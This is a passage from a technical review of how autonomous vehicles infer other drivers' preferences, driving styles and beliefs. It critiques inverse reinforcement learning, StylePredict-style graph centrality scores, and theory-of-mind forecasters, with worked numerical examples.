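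Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity. The first is between rewards that always lead to the same behaviour. For example, multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, doesn't change which behaviour is best. The second, more serious kind is between rewards that would lead to different behaviour in some situations, but not in those observed so far.

If a driver faces ten situations with two possible actions in each, there are twenty rewards to infer. The driver's behaviour supplies only ten independent probabilities, because the two in each situation add up to one. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists often make up the difference by assuming a value for the reward of one action in each situation. If those assumed values are wrong, the model can still fit the observed behaviour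 perfectly, but its predictions may fail when conditions change.

Rawat and Rust also show how to fit a reward to any behaviour, by setting each action's reward to the logarithm of its probability. If a driver overtakes lorries 73% of the time, the rewards are −0.31 for overtaking and −1.31 for staying behind. The exponential rule turns these back into 73% and 27%. This reward only restates the behaviour, so it would still predict 73% on a road where overtaking saves no time.

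### A slow car in place of a slow lorry

Now suppose this driver's reason for overtaking is either a dislike of lorries or a dislike of going slowly. Overtaking costs 1 point of effort under both explanations. Under the first, following any lorry costs 2 points. Under the second, following any slow vehicle costs 2 points. With β = 1, the probabilities of overtaking are:

| Vehicle ahead | Driver dislikes lorries | Driver dislikes going slowly |
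|---|---|---|
| Slow lorry | 73% | 73% |
| Slow car | 27% | 73% |
| Lorry at the speed the driver wants | 73% | 27% |

If all the lorries on a road are slow and all the cars are fast, no amount of recording there will show whether a driver overtakes lorries out of dislike for going slowly or for following lorries. The driver's behaviour behind a slow car helps distinguish the two. If both explanations start out equally likely and the driver overtakes one slow car, the probability that the driver dislikes going slowly rises to 0.73. If the driver overtakes three slow cars in a row, it rises to 0.95.

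The natural remedy is therefore to observe people in more varied situations. Amin and Singh prove that a small number of well-chosen environments can reveal everything about a reward except its units, if the experimenter can freely choose what each action leads to. According to Rawat and Rust, Cao and colleagues showed in 2021 that two sufficiently different environments can be enough. An ego vehicle can't send a passing driver to a different road, but researchers can record the same drivers in several places. The remedy also depends on knowing how people turn preferences into actions, which Amin and Singh assume people do perfectly.

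### When nobody knows how a person chooses

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) do not assume that people act rationally. They use the word "planner" for whatever turns a person's preferences into actions, including biases and mistakes. With no restriction on the planner, any behaviour fits any preferences, because one possible planner ignores the preferences and always produces the observed behaviour.

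A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the planner and the reward. By this measure, some of the simplest explanations of the driver who overtakes lorries are absurd:

- The driver wants nothing and follows a fixed list of actions.
- The driver wants, at each moment, to do exactly what they are doing.
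- The driver wants the opposite of what they do and always picks the worst option.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these explanations are short because they add almost nothing to that minimum. A realistic explanation has to add more, such as how far the driver misjudges the speed of oncoming cars. Reversing both the reward and the planner also gives an explanation that fits just as well and is nearly the same length. Simplicity therefore can't be used to determine whether drivers want to avoid collisions or want to collide and keep failing.

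The argument depends on using a reasonable programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are longer. The reversal doesn't depend on that conjecture. More varied roads don't solve the problem either, since a driver who always picks the worst option could do so on every road.

Assumptions about what people plausibly want and how they go wrong can solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and point out that people often agree about one another's motives, so they must already share some of these assumptions. It is safe to assume that drivers don't want to crash, but much less safe to assume that their errors are equally common in every situation, as a fixed β implies.

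### Small errors in the model of the driver

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out how far a person's behaviour can depart from each of three standard models of human choice before the inferred reward becomes faulty. The models are perfect choice, noisy rationality and a version of maximum entropy for sequences of decisions. In a second paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they conclude that very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the reward, so a roughly right model may not be enough.

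*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends this to assumptions about what each action leads to and how much people discount the future. Suppose a driver gives up 1 point of progress about half the time to avoid braking hard four seconds later. The driver must then be roughly indifferent between the two. If the driver discounts by 10% a second, braking hard is as bad as losing 1 / 0.9⁴ ≈ 1.5 points of progress. At 30% a second, it is as bad as losing 1 / 0.7⁴ ≈ 4.2 points. The inferred dislike of hard braking is nearly three times as strong at the higher discount rate, even though the recordings are the same.

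These theorems show how badly an inference can go wrong, but not how often that happens on real roads. The frequency depends on how drivers depart from noisy rationality, and researchers have tested two main alternatives to that model.

### Drivers who misjudge risk

If β isn't negative, noisy rationality never predicts that people will choose the worse option more than half the time. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) looked for a case where people do. They asked 30 people online to imagine returning a hire car and approaching a yellow light. Driving on risked a $500 ticket if the light turned red, while stopping meant a fine for returning the car late. The chance of a red light was either 5% or 95%. Driving on was the better bet at 5%, but most people chose to stop at both levels of risk.

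Kwon and colleagues compared noisy rationality with cumulative prospect theory, a model from behavioural economics in which people distort both outcomes and probabilities. In this theory, a probability p has the weight

w(p) = pᶜ / (pᶜ + (1 − p)ᶜ)^(1/c).

A driver with c = 0.67 treats a 5% chance as about 12%, and a 95% chance as about 84%. A 5% risk of a $500 ticket then feels like a cost of $58 instead of $25. If the late fine were $40, this driver would stop, even though driving on costs less on average.

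Noisy rationality and prospect theory matched people's answers equally well when the light usually turned red, but prospect theory did much better when the light rarely turned red. Kwon and colleagues tested each model on the same answers they had used to fit it, which gave prospect theory an advantage because it has six adjustable parameters and noisy rationality has only one.

They conclude that people overestimated the risk of a red light, but people might have judged the risk correctly and had other reasons to avoid running a red light, such as the danger of hitting someone. Stopping is a mistake only if drivers care about nothing but the money, so the experiment has the same ambiguity it was meant to help resolve.

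Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable Modelling of Driving Behaviors in Interactive Driving Scenarios*, applied prospect theory to real driving data from 67 pairs of cars at a roundabout, one entering and one already on it. They first learned a reward from driving that involved no decision about who would go first, then used the decisions to enter or wait to learn how drivers weigh probabilities. This separates preferences from bias only if drivers have the same preferences in both settings.

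Their model predicted 95% of the decisions correctly, compared with 82% for a rule based on which car would reach the crossing point first. A neural network scored 97% when clips of the same pair of cars could appear in both training and testing, but only 65% on new pairs. Sun and colleagues do not say which kind of test they used for their own model. They also didn't test it with undistorted probabilities, so the 95% is weak evidence that drivers misjudge risk.

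### Drivers who act to avoid surprise

Active inference, a theory from neuroscience, describes people as acting to reduce surprise. A modelled driver has beliefs about what will happen next and prefers certain observations, such as a comfortable gap. The driver chooses actions that should lead to those observations, and may also act to reduce uncertainty. Beliefs and preferences are separate parts of the model, but it may not be possible to tell them apart from data.

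Wei, McDonald and colleagues (2023), in *An Active Inference Model of Car Following*, found that their method couldn't tell a driver who wants a short gap from one who expects the gap to grow. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) had proposed estimating a person's beliefs about the consequences of actions together with the reward, but this adds more unknowns. Wei and colleagues limited the possibilities by favouring beliefs that predict the recorded traffic well, which in effect assumes that drivers know roughly how gaps change. The model then learned a preference for following 18 metres behind the car in front, at the same speed. A different assumption about drivers' beliefs could have given a different gap.

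The data were 1,254 recordings from a Chinese highway, averaging 14 seconds. For new vehicles in the lanes it had trained on, the active-inference model predicted acceleration better than a standard car-following formula and two neural networks. In the opposite lanes, where traffic was faster and less dense, it was still more accurate than the formula and about as accurate as the networks. When the models controlled a simulated car, the simpler network kept it closest to the recorded positions, followed by the active-inference model. In the denser lanes, the active-inference models from some training runs caused collisions with the car in front, while the formula caused none.

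In *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*, Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2025) modelled how drivers respond to emergencies. Their modelled driver expects others to follow the rules, can't perceive small changes in how fast a vehicle is approaching, makes a new plan only after enough surprise has built up, and considers a limited number of plans. They adjusted the model by hand using two situations, a braking car ahead and an oncoming car that crosses into the driver's lane. They then tested it on a third, in which a car turns into the driver's path at a junction. In that test, the model's median reaction times were generally within 0.2 seconds of those of people in a driving simulator.

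Drivers' errors could easily be mistaken for preferences. When an oncoming car crossed over at a medium angle in a simulator, most people crashed, and so did the modelled driver in 82% of runs. Letting the modelled driver consider ten times as many plans reduced this to 52%. Removing the random variation from its predictions of the other car's path prevented every crash. Its preferences were the same each time. If we had assumed that drivers choose almost perfectly, we would have concluded from the crashes that they cared little about avoiding them.

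Uncertainty and limited planning can explain the crashes, but other explanations could fit too. Schumann and colleagues chose the preferences themselves and used the same ones for everyone. Removing the modelled driver's motive to reduce uncertainty made almost no difference in these emergencies, so the results give little reason to prefer active inference to other models that plan with uncertain beliefs.

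### Averaging the rewards that fit

If several rewards fit a person's behaviour, one option is to average them. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) developed this approach in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* for machines that must carry a person's behaviour over to a new setting. They argue that picking an arbitrary reward that fits is too optimistic and that preparing for the worst one can be too cautious, so they look for the plan that does best on average across the rewards that fit. Because a plan's value is a weighted sum of rewards, this is also the best plan for the average reward, or centroid, which they calculate with a formula.

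In the lorry example, the average reward subtracts 1 point for following a slow car, the same as for overtaking, so the predicted chance of overtaking is 50%. Using the average is a reasonable hedge for a machine that needs a single plan. A motion predictor would do better to keep both rewards, each with its own probability, because a driver who overtakes one slow car will probably overtake the next.

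An average also requires a prior over the rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that giving all rewards equal weight favours some behaviours. Suppose a left turn leads to one destination and a right turn leads to a choice of two. If we assign rewards to the three destinations at random, turning right will be best two times out of three. Lazzati and Metelli correct this by making every behaviour equally likely at the start. That is sensible when we know nothing about the person, but we know a good deal about drivers, so a prior for traffic should treat steering into other cars as less likely than avoiding them.

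### What a forecast needs

A motion predictor may not need a driver's true preferences. If two reward functions give the same forecasts wherever the ego vehicle goes, choosing the wrong one does no harm. Amin and Singh call predicting or imitating behaviour "a perfectly reasonable objective", although their aim is to identify the reward.

This reply holds for most short forecasts on roads like those in the recordings. Rawat and Rust report that certain predictions are the same under every reward that fits the observed behaviour, so the reply also holds in some new conditions. Wu and colleagues' reward predicted merges almost as well on a new road layout, and that result holds whether or not the reward's weights describe what drivers care about.

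The reply fails when the rewards that fit the recordings give different forecasts, as they do for the slow car. An automated car can create such situations by driving differently from people. If it merges more slowly than the human drivers in the recordings, whether other drivers let it in may depend on why drivers yielded in the recordings.

It also fails when the reward is supposed to represent what someone wants. To weigh the slowing driver's interests against those of its passengers, a car must estimate how much that driver minds waiting, but a driver with a 73% chance of yielding might mind a little or a lot. The same problem arises when a car learns to drive the way its owner likes. If the owner often brakes late because of inattention and the designers treat this as a preference, the car will learn to brake late.

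## Driving style read from a graph of the traffic

A predictor can also describe how drivers drive rather than what they want. If the driver in the next lane has spent the past minute overtaking one car after another, the ego vehicle has some reason not to rely on that driver's courtesy, whatever the motive. In *StylePredict*, Chandra, Bera and Manocha (2020) infer driving style from how a car moves relative to the cars around it. They call their method a machine theory of mind because people judge strangers on the road in a similar way. Someone who sees a car weaving through traffic usually concludes that its driver is aggressive and keeps away.

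StylePredict uses a definition from traffic psychology, in which a "global behaviour" such as aggressive driving consists of several "specific styles". It scores four aggressive styles: overspeeding, overtaking, sudden lane changes and weaving. A driver who keeps a steady speed and stays in lane counts as conservative. The traffic psychology scheme also lists "responding to pressure from other drivers" as a conservative style, which sounds much like yielding, but StylePredict leaves it out.

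### The case against learning rewards

Chandra and colleagues object that inverse reinforcement learning needs a lot of data, learns rewards that fit only the situations in that data, and is sensitive to noise. They add that StylePredict needs no manual tuning.

The objection about the amount of data needed is weak. The example given is a method that needs 32 million samples, but that figure comes from work by Rabinowitz and colleagues on neural networks that predict artificial agents in small grid worlds. Wu and colleagues learned a reward for merging from only 150 pairs of cars, and it worked on a new road layout. Their reward for free driving transferred badly, which supports the second objection.

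The worry about noise is reasonable, because rewards often depend on acceleration and jerk. When positions are recorded ten times a second, a 10-centimetre error in one position changes the calculated acceleration by at least 10 m/s² before any smoothing. StylePredict still needs tuning, because someone has to choose how close two cars must be to count as neighbours and how long a stretch of driving to analyse.

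### From positions to a style score

StylePredict takes four steps:

1. At each moment it builds a traffic graph, a network with one node for each vehicle and a link between any two vehicles closer than a set threshold. Each link carries the distance between them.
2. It calculates two centralities, which are numbers describing a vehicle's place in the network. *Closeness centrality* is the number of other vehicles divided by the sum of the shortest distances to them along the links. *Degree centrality* is a running count of the vehicles that this one has come near for the first time, leaving out any that are going faster.
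3. It fits a quadratic curve, β₀ + β₁t + β₂t², to each centrality over time.
4. It takes the size of the curve's first derivative as the "likelihood" of a style and the size of the second derivative as its "intensity".

The measure of overspeeding is based on degree centrality, since a fast driver keeps catching up with slower cars. Suppose a car has met a total of 0, 1, 3 and 6 slower cars after 0, 1, 2 and 3 seconds. The curve 0.5t + 0.5t² passes through all four points. Its slope is 0.5 + t, so the likelihood score at three seconds is 3.5. This score is a rate, in new slower cars per second, not a probability. The intensity is 1 throughout. A car that meets no slower cars scores 0 on both measures.

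Closeness centrality is used to detect overtaking, sudden lane changes and weaving. A car's closeness is the number of other cars divided by the sum of its distances to them. If five cars drive side by side in lanes 4 metres apart, the middle car's closeness is 4 / (4 + 4 + 8 + 8) ≈ 0.17, and an outer car's is 4 / (4 + 8 + 12 + 16) = 0.10. A car that moves from the edge of the group to the middle therefore gains closeness, and the faster it does so, the higher its score.

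Both scores depend on the surrounding traffic as well as on the driver. Someone doing twice the speed limit on an empty road looks conservative because they meet no other cars. A driver who keeps to the limit while passing a long queue for an exit appears to be overspeeding. If a group of cars spreads out and all the gaps double, every car's closeness halves, and every driver gets some score for overtaking even though nobody has changed lanes.

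The slowing car in the next lane probably meets no new slower cars while it brakes, so its overspeeding score is zero whether the driver is yielding, turning or reacting to a hazard. Only the driver's earlier behaviour could help distinguish these explanations.

### One curve cannot follow a weaving car

StylePredict measures the likelihood of weaving by counting the turning points of the closeness curve, where it switches between rising and falling. But the curve is a quadratic, which has only one turning point, so the count can never exceed one.

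Suppose a car weaves so that its closeness, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0 at five successive seconds. The best-fitting quadratic is a single low hump that peaks at the third reading, when the car's actual closeness was 0. The fitted curve therefore doesn't show how many times the car swerved or when.

A quadratic also causes trouble for the other styles, because its slope changes steadily in one direction and so is always steepest at the beginning or end of the period. A method that selects the moment of highest likelihood would always select the first or last frame. Fitting many short, overlapping curves would solve both problems, but neither the 2020 paper nor its successor, *Using Graph-Theoretic Machine Learning to Predict Human Driver Behavior* (Chandra, Bera and Manocha, 2021), describes doing so. Both specify a quadratic and still count turning points.

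The evidence that the method withstands noise also has a gap. In the supplement to the 2020 paper, Chandra and colleagues prove that errors in the fitted curve grow only in proportion to the noise. Their proof adds the noise to the centrality values, but a sensor's errors are in the positions. If the threshold for a link is 10 metres and the sensor places a slower car at 9.9 metres when it is at 10.2, degree centrality rises by one. The count is cumulative, so the error remains. In simulations for the 2021 paper, the largest noise was 0.1, which gave a timing error of 0.05 seconds, but a real miscount is at least ten times as large as that noise.

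### Finding the moment of a manoeuvre

Chandra and colleagues tested StylePredict on recordings from Pittsburgh, Singapore, Beijing and New Delhi. People watched the videos and marked when each aggressive manoeuvre began and ended, and averaging their answers gave one moment for each. The timing error is the gap between that moment and the moment when StylePredict's likelihood score was highest. The table gives the average in seconds:

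| City | Overspeeding | Overtaking | Sudden lane change | Weaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.26 |
| Singapore | 0.54 | 0.88 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| Beijing | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| New Delhi | 0.81 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.06 |

Only two of the sixteen errors exceed a second. Both are from Singapore, where the video had two frames per second, so even the largest is less than three frames. These figures are hard to judge without knowing how well a simple guess would do, such as always choosing the middle of the clip.

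Some of the error may also come from the viewers. In the 2021 simulations, the timing error rose from 0.08 seconds with five vehicles to 0.79 seconds with 25. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to people noticing manoeuvres later in dense traffic. If they are right, a larger error doesn't necessarily mean the method did worse.

### A style or a state of mind

Timing error does not measure whether the method applies the right label. Chandra and colleagues give no classification accuracy in 2020 because, they write, it "always turns out to be 100%" for a rule-based model. This is a weakness in the evidence. If "overspeeding" is defined as a rise in a car's count of slower neighbours, no other information about the driver could prove the label wrong.

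Calling a driver aggressive is a claim about a mental trait, and it could be wrong. A normally patient person rushing a relative to hospital might pass just as many cars as an aggressive driver. An aggressive driver should also differ from others in ways the score doesn't include, such as their answers to a questionnaire about driving habits or how often they refuse to let someone merge. Neither paper checks for such differences, or whether a driver's score stays the same from one trip to the next.

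In a 2021 test that the method could have failed, Chandra and colleagues trained a small neural network on the fitted curves to label drivers in Argoverse recordings as aggressive or conservative. Its accuracy was 89.9%, compared with 65.5% and 62.5% for two earlier methods. Logistic regression on the same curves reached only 69.9%, so the choice of classifier mattered a good deal. The paper doesn't report the share of aggressive drivers, so it is unclear how accurate it would have been to give every driver the same label.

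These comparisons used as their standard the judgments of 35 people with driving experience in at least two of the four countries. They were asked to look for overspeeding, overtaking, sudden lane changes and weaving, the same signs that the method's rules describe. The result shows that StylePredict's curves contain much of what onlookers mean by aggressive driving. But as with the labels of pedestrians' intentions, the onlookers could be wrong about the person they were watching.

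"Theory of mind" is therefore a generous name for what StylePredict does, since the term usually refers to attributing beliefs, desires and intentions, and StylePredict outputs none of these. Chandra and colleagues motivate it with the example of a driver who wants to change lanes and has to judge whether another driver will allow it. Their method could show that the other driver has been driving conservatively, but someone would still have to find out how often conservative drivers let others in. The 2021 paper covers only straight roads and leaves merging to future work.

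That paper also trains a simulated automated car among other cars whose driving style the researchers set. In dense traffic, one version of the automated car averaged 19.7 m/s among conservative drivers and 28.8 m/s when many of the drivers were aggressive. Chandra and colleagues interpret this as the car adapting to the other drivers' style. But the aggressive drivers aimed for 40 m/s and the conservative ones for 25 m/s, so a car that only kept up with traffic would have shown the same difference.

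### Style scores inside neural forecasters

Later systems use centrality to improve forecasts of where a car will go. *Towards Human-Like Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes one called HiT, which calculates degree, closeness and eigenvector centrality for each vehicle. Eigenvector centrality is high for vehicles linked to other well-connected vehicles. HiT's versions of degree and closeness also depend on speed and acceleration, so they change when a neighbour accelerates, even if no link has appeared or vanished.

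HiT then takes the first and second derivatives of each car's centrality, as StylePredict does. Hand-written rules turn them into an aggressiveness score from 0 to 1. For example, if a car's centrality is changing fast and the rate of change is itself changing moderately, its aggressiveness is high. The system groups drivers with similar scores, and a neural network combines this information with a separate analysis of how the vehicles interact to predict a set of possible trajectories and their probabilities.

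Liao and colleagues tested HiT on the NGSIM motorway recordings, with three seconds of history. They then removed or replaced parts of it. The errors below are root-mean-square errors in metres, which give large misses extra weight:

| Forecaster | Error at 2 seconds | Error at 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| HiT | 0.90 | 2.87 |
| HiT with ordinary degree and closeness | 1.08 | 2.97 |
| HiT without its interaction module | 1.57 | 3.56 |
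| HiT without its behaviour module | 1.89 | 3.87 |
| HLTP++ (2024) | 0.98 | 3.02 |
| M-LSTM (2018) | 1.26 | 4.66 |

Removing HiT's behaviour module, which contains all the centralities and the aggressiveness score, adds a full metre to the five-second error. Much of this loss probably comes from taking a large part out of a network designed around it, so the result isn't strong evidence for modelling style. At two seconds, HiT without the module has an error of 1.89 metres, much worse than that of M-LSTM, a far simpler network from 2018 that doesn't use style scores.

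The module also receives no information that the rest of the network lacks, since its scores summarise the recorded motion, as do intention labels derived from trajectories. A fairer test would replace the module with an ordinary network of the same size and with the same inputs. The closest published comparison uses ordinary centralities instead of the refined ones, and the five-second error rises by only 0.10 metres. So the refined definitions help a little, but it is still unknown how much of HiT's accuracy depends on using centrality at all.

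Liao and colleagues divided the recordings by HiT's own aggressiveness score and reported the error for each group. At five seconds, the module reduced the error by nearly the same amount in all three groups: 1.04 metres for the least aggressive drivers, 0.98 for the middle group and 1.02 for the most aggressive. If the scores helped because they identify unusual drivers, the reduction should have been greatest for those drivers.

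The score may reflect how freely traffic was flowing as much as how aggressively people drove. Average speed was 33 km/h in the lowest group and 62 km/h in the highest, a speed that is impossible in a traffic jam. Drivers in the highest group also kept an average of 2.1 seconds behind the car in front, slightly more than the two seconds that driving instructors commonly recommend.

The meaning of a centrality can easily change from one system to another. *Minds on the Move* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents CITF, which describes drivers with six kinds of centrality. Its formula for degree centrality adds the number of all current neighbours at every step, so the slope of the total measures crowding. StylePredict counts only neighbours that are new and no faster than the car, so its slope measures overspeeding. A car stuck in a queue with the same four neighbours would have totals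 of 4, 8, 12 and 16 in CITF, which is a steep slope, but in StylePredict the slope would be zero once the car had met them.

On NGSIM, CITF's long-term forecasts improve on earlier methods by 12.0%. CITF also measures collision risk, so this result doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the centralities.

### Links that a network learns

In StylePredict, a person defines the links between vehicles in advance. Two vehicles 9 metres apart are linked, while two that are 11 metres apart may not be, whether or not either driver affects the other. The links also have no direction, although a driver usually responds more to the car in front than to the car behind.

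Graph neural networks learn part of this from data. Each vehicle starts with a list of numbers describing its motion, and the network repeatedly updates that list by combining it with the neighbours' lists. Training adjusts how the lists are combined so as to reduce the forecasting error. The links may still follow a fixed rule. In one part of CITF, distance determines the links, and the network learns how to process the information passed along them. The weight of each link, as printed, is the distance itself. This seems a poor description of who affects a driver, because a neighbour 30 metres away starts with six times the weight of one 5 metres away.

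Alongside the hand-defined centralities, HiT's interaction module uses attention, which learns how much each neighbour should count. The network scores each neighbour by comparing its description with the target car's, then converts the scores into weights that add up to one. If three neighbours score 2, 1 and 0, their weights are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The weights can change from moment to moment, so a distant car that has just braked could count for more than one driving steadily alongside.

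A learned weight shows which vehicles are useful for forecasting another's motion, but those vehicles don't always influence it. Two drivers may brake together because both have seen a red light. The motion of one then helps predict the motion of the other, even if neither is paying attention to the other.

A hand-defined graph is easier to check than a learned one, because an engineer can trace a high StylePredict score to the particular cars that the driver passed. The score itself also needs no training data, and Chandra and colleagues chose small classifiers over graph neural networks to limit the data they needed. A learned graph is the more natural choice for forecasting when recordings are plentiful.

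### The same manoeuvre in different traffic

Chandra and colleagues use StylePredict to compare traffic cultures. In 2020 they concluded that drivers in the sparser, more uniform traffic of the United States and Singapore tend towards styles along the road, such as overspeeding, while drivers in India and China tend towards sideways ones, such as weaving and overtaking. The 2021 paper by Chandra and colleagues gives the share of each style among the manoeuvres in its recordings:

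| City | Overspeeding | Overtaking | Sudden lane change | Weaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pittsburgh | 83% | 2% | 14% | 1% |
| Singapore | 27% | 27% | 27% | 18% |
| Beijing | 24% | 32% | 36% | 8% |
| New Delhi | 16% | 40% | 28% | 16% |

Pittsburgh stands out, but Singapore looks much more like Beijing than the 2020 conclusion implies. Singapore's four percentages are the same as those the 2020 paper gave for India, so one of the papers has probably assigned them to the wrong country. The same percentages would result from just eleven manoeuvres, divided three, three, three and two. If there were so few, one or two more swerves would change the percentages noticeably.

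The 2020 paper also cites the timing errors as support for its conclusion, because the method times sideways manoeuvres more precisely in India and China. But precise timing doesn't show that a manoeuvre is common. In Pittsburgh, the errors are almost identical for overspeeding (an 83% share), sudden lane changes (14%) and weaving (1%).

Overspeeding scores are also hard to compare between cities, because they depend on traffic density. A car travelling 5 m/s faster than the others meets a new one every ten seconds if they are 50 metres apart, and every five seconds if they are 25 metres apart. The same driver at the same speed would score twice as high in the denser traffic.

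A manoeuvre can also mean different things in different places. In Pittsburgh, where most people keep to their lanes, a driver who weaves is doing something unusual and perhaps aggressive. Chandra and colleagues say that vehicles in Indian and Chinese traffic don't follow lanes, so moving sideways into a gap may be the ordinary way to make progress there. They conclude from the small timing errors that cultural norms don't affect their method. The errors show that the method can find the moment of a swerve in all four cities, but not that a swerve reflects the same driving style in each.

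One remedy would be to compare each driver with others in the same place. Suppose the average score is 1 in one city and 3 in another, with a standard deviation of 1 in both. A driver who scores 3.5 would be unusual in the first city, at 2.5 standard deviations above average, but not in the second, at 0.5. But this would require recordings from every city, and StylePredict's main attraction was that it did not need them.

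Local averages would not help with drivers who have little chance to show a style. In a traffic jam, an impatient driver and a patient one both stay in their lanes and meet no new cars, so they get the same score. The ego vehicle would infer the most about drivers who are overtaking and very little about one who has been following steadily in the next lane, though it often needs that driver's cooperation to merge.

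## Beliefs: what a driver has seen and what they expect

A driver following steadily in the next lane may be willing to let the ego vehicle in but not have noticed its indicator. A measure of the driver's style or preferences would not reveal this, so the ego vehicle also needs to estimate what the driver believes.

In the strict sense, theory of mind means predicting people's actions from their beliefs, even when those beliefs are false. False beliefs are the real test of this ability because, when people's beliefs are true, anyone who knows the facts can often predict their actions without considering what they believe.

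### A cyclist behind a van

*A Review on Machine Theory of Mind* (2023) describes a short story that psychologists use to test for theory of mind. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The psychologists then ask where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. Someone who tracks only the marble will answer "in the box", while someone who tracks Sally's belief will answer "in the basket".

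In a traffic version, an oncoming driver might want to turn across the ego vehicle's side of the road into a side street. The driver checks the cycle lane, which is empty. A delivery van then pulls up and blocks the driver's view of the lane before a cyclist comes along it. The ego vehicle, further back on the same side, can detect the cyclist.

A model that assumes the driver knows what the ego vehicle knows will predict that the driver brakes and lets the cyclist pass. If the model instead represents the driver's own belief, it will predict that the driver turns, which gives the ego vehicle a reason to sound its horn. Neither StylePredict nor DriveMind estimates the driver's belief.

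### Inferring beliefs and desires together

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum set out a method for this in 2011, called Bayesian theory of mind. Cuzzolin (2026), in *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, describes it as the mainstream way to handle uncertainty about mental states. It infers what a person believes and what they want at the same time:

P(b, d | a, s) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(b | s) × P(d).

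Here b is a belief, d is a desire, a is the observed action, and s is what the person could see. The sign ∝ means that the results still need rescaling to sum to 1. To find P(a | b, d), we ask how likely someone with desire d would be to take action a if belief b were true.

Suppose turning at once is worth 2 points more than waiting, but cutting across a cyclist subtracts 6 points for a careful driver and 1 point for a pushy one. By the exponential rule with β = 1, a driver who thinks the lane is empty turns at once with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−2)) ≈ 0.88, whether careful or pushy. A driver who knows about the cyclist turns at once with probability 0.02 if careful and 0.73 if pushy.

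Suppose also that nine drivers in ten are careful. When the van blocks the view, the probability that the driver thinks the lane is empty is 0.8 rather than 1, because the driver might have glimpsed the cyclist earlier. With a clear view it is 0.1 rather than 0, because some drivers don't look. The model predicts that the driver will turn at once with probability 0.72 if the van is there and 0.17 if it isn't. A model that assumes the driver knows about the cyclist would predict 0.09 in both cases.

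If the driver does turn at once, the posteriors are:

| Driver's belief | Driver's preference | Posterior with the van | Posterior with a clear view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane is empty | Careful | 0.88 | 0.47 |
| Lane is empty | Pushy | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Cyclist is coming | Careful | less than 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Cyclist is coming | Pushy | 0.02 | 0.39 |

If the driver has a clear view, turning at once raises the probability that they are pushy from 0.10 to 0.44. If the van blocks their view, the probability rises only to 0.12, because they may have turned without seeing the cyclist. Under the model that assumes the driver knows about the cyclist, the probability would be 0.82, and the ego vehicle would then predict reckless driving from someone who is probably careful.

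The calculation separates belief from preference only because the van's position gives independent evidence about the belief. Positions give weaker evidence about the slowing driver in the next lane. They show that this driver could see the ego vehicle's indicator, but not whether the driver was looking at it.

### Networks that learn to predict minds

Listing every possible belief soon becomes impractical. If ten places around a junction might each hide someone, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and the method has to work out a sensible action for each. A neural network can instead learn from examples how behaviour depends on what someone has seen.

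In *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018), Rabinowitz and colleagues trained a network called ToMNet on artificial agents moving around a small grid. ToMNet predicts what an agent will do next from examples of its past behaviour and the start of its current run. Some agents could see only part of the grid, so they could be wrong about where things were. ToMNet learned to account for these mistakes in its predictions without any labels for beliefs. With such labels, it could also learn to output the agents' beliefs.

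However, good predictions don't show that a network represents beliefs. *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) includes a replication of ToMNet that accurately predicted agents' paths in a grid version of the Sally story. About 10% of the training data came from false-belief scenes, and the paper attributes the network's success mainly to recognising patterns from those scenes. A network that has seen many agents return to where an object used to be can learn to predict this without representing their belief that the object is still there.

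Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *HiVAE*, moved from small grids to a real university campus, with a map of 3,185 places and about 9,000 links between them. Their system predicts where a walker is going in three steps:

1. One network reads the path so far, another reads the map, and the system combines their outputs.
2. From this combination it infers three short lists of numbers, one after another. The first is named "belief", the second "desire" and the third "intention", and each depends on the ones before it.
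3. A final network turns the three lists into a probability for every place on the map.

The walkers were simulated. Each of 100 had its own favourite destinations and made 1,000 trips, always by the shortest path. Doering and colleagues trained the system on 70% of each walker's trips and tested it on the rest. Their Brier score adds up the squared errors over all the places, so it runs from 0 to 2, and spreading the probability evenly would score about 1:

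| Method | 25% of path seen | 50% | 75% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian theory of mind | 0.956 | 0.912 | 0.740 | 0.420 |
| GRU, a recurrent network | 1.536 | 1.585 | 1.456 | 0.540 |
| ToMNet | 0.858 | 0.745 | 0.722 | 0.718 |
| HiVAE | 0.104 | 0.104 | 0.102 | 0.102 |

HiVAE's scores are by far the best, but they change suspiciously little along the path. A quarter of the way along, a walker could usually still be heading for many places, and near the end for only a few, so a method that infers the destination from movement should improve a great deal. HiVAE's scores look more like those of a forecaster that is completely certain from the start, right on 95% of trips, and never corrects its forecast on the other 5%. Such a forecaster would score 0.10 throughout.

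One explanation is that the network recognised trips from its training data, since the shortest path between two places is always the same. Information about the rest of the route might also have leaked into the input. Knowledge of each walker's habits is a less likely explanation, because HiVAE treats all walkers alike and its score worsened by only 0.02 to 0.03 when Doering and colleagues gave the walkers substantially different preferences.

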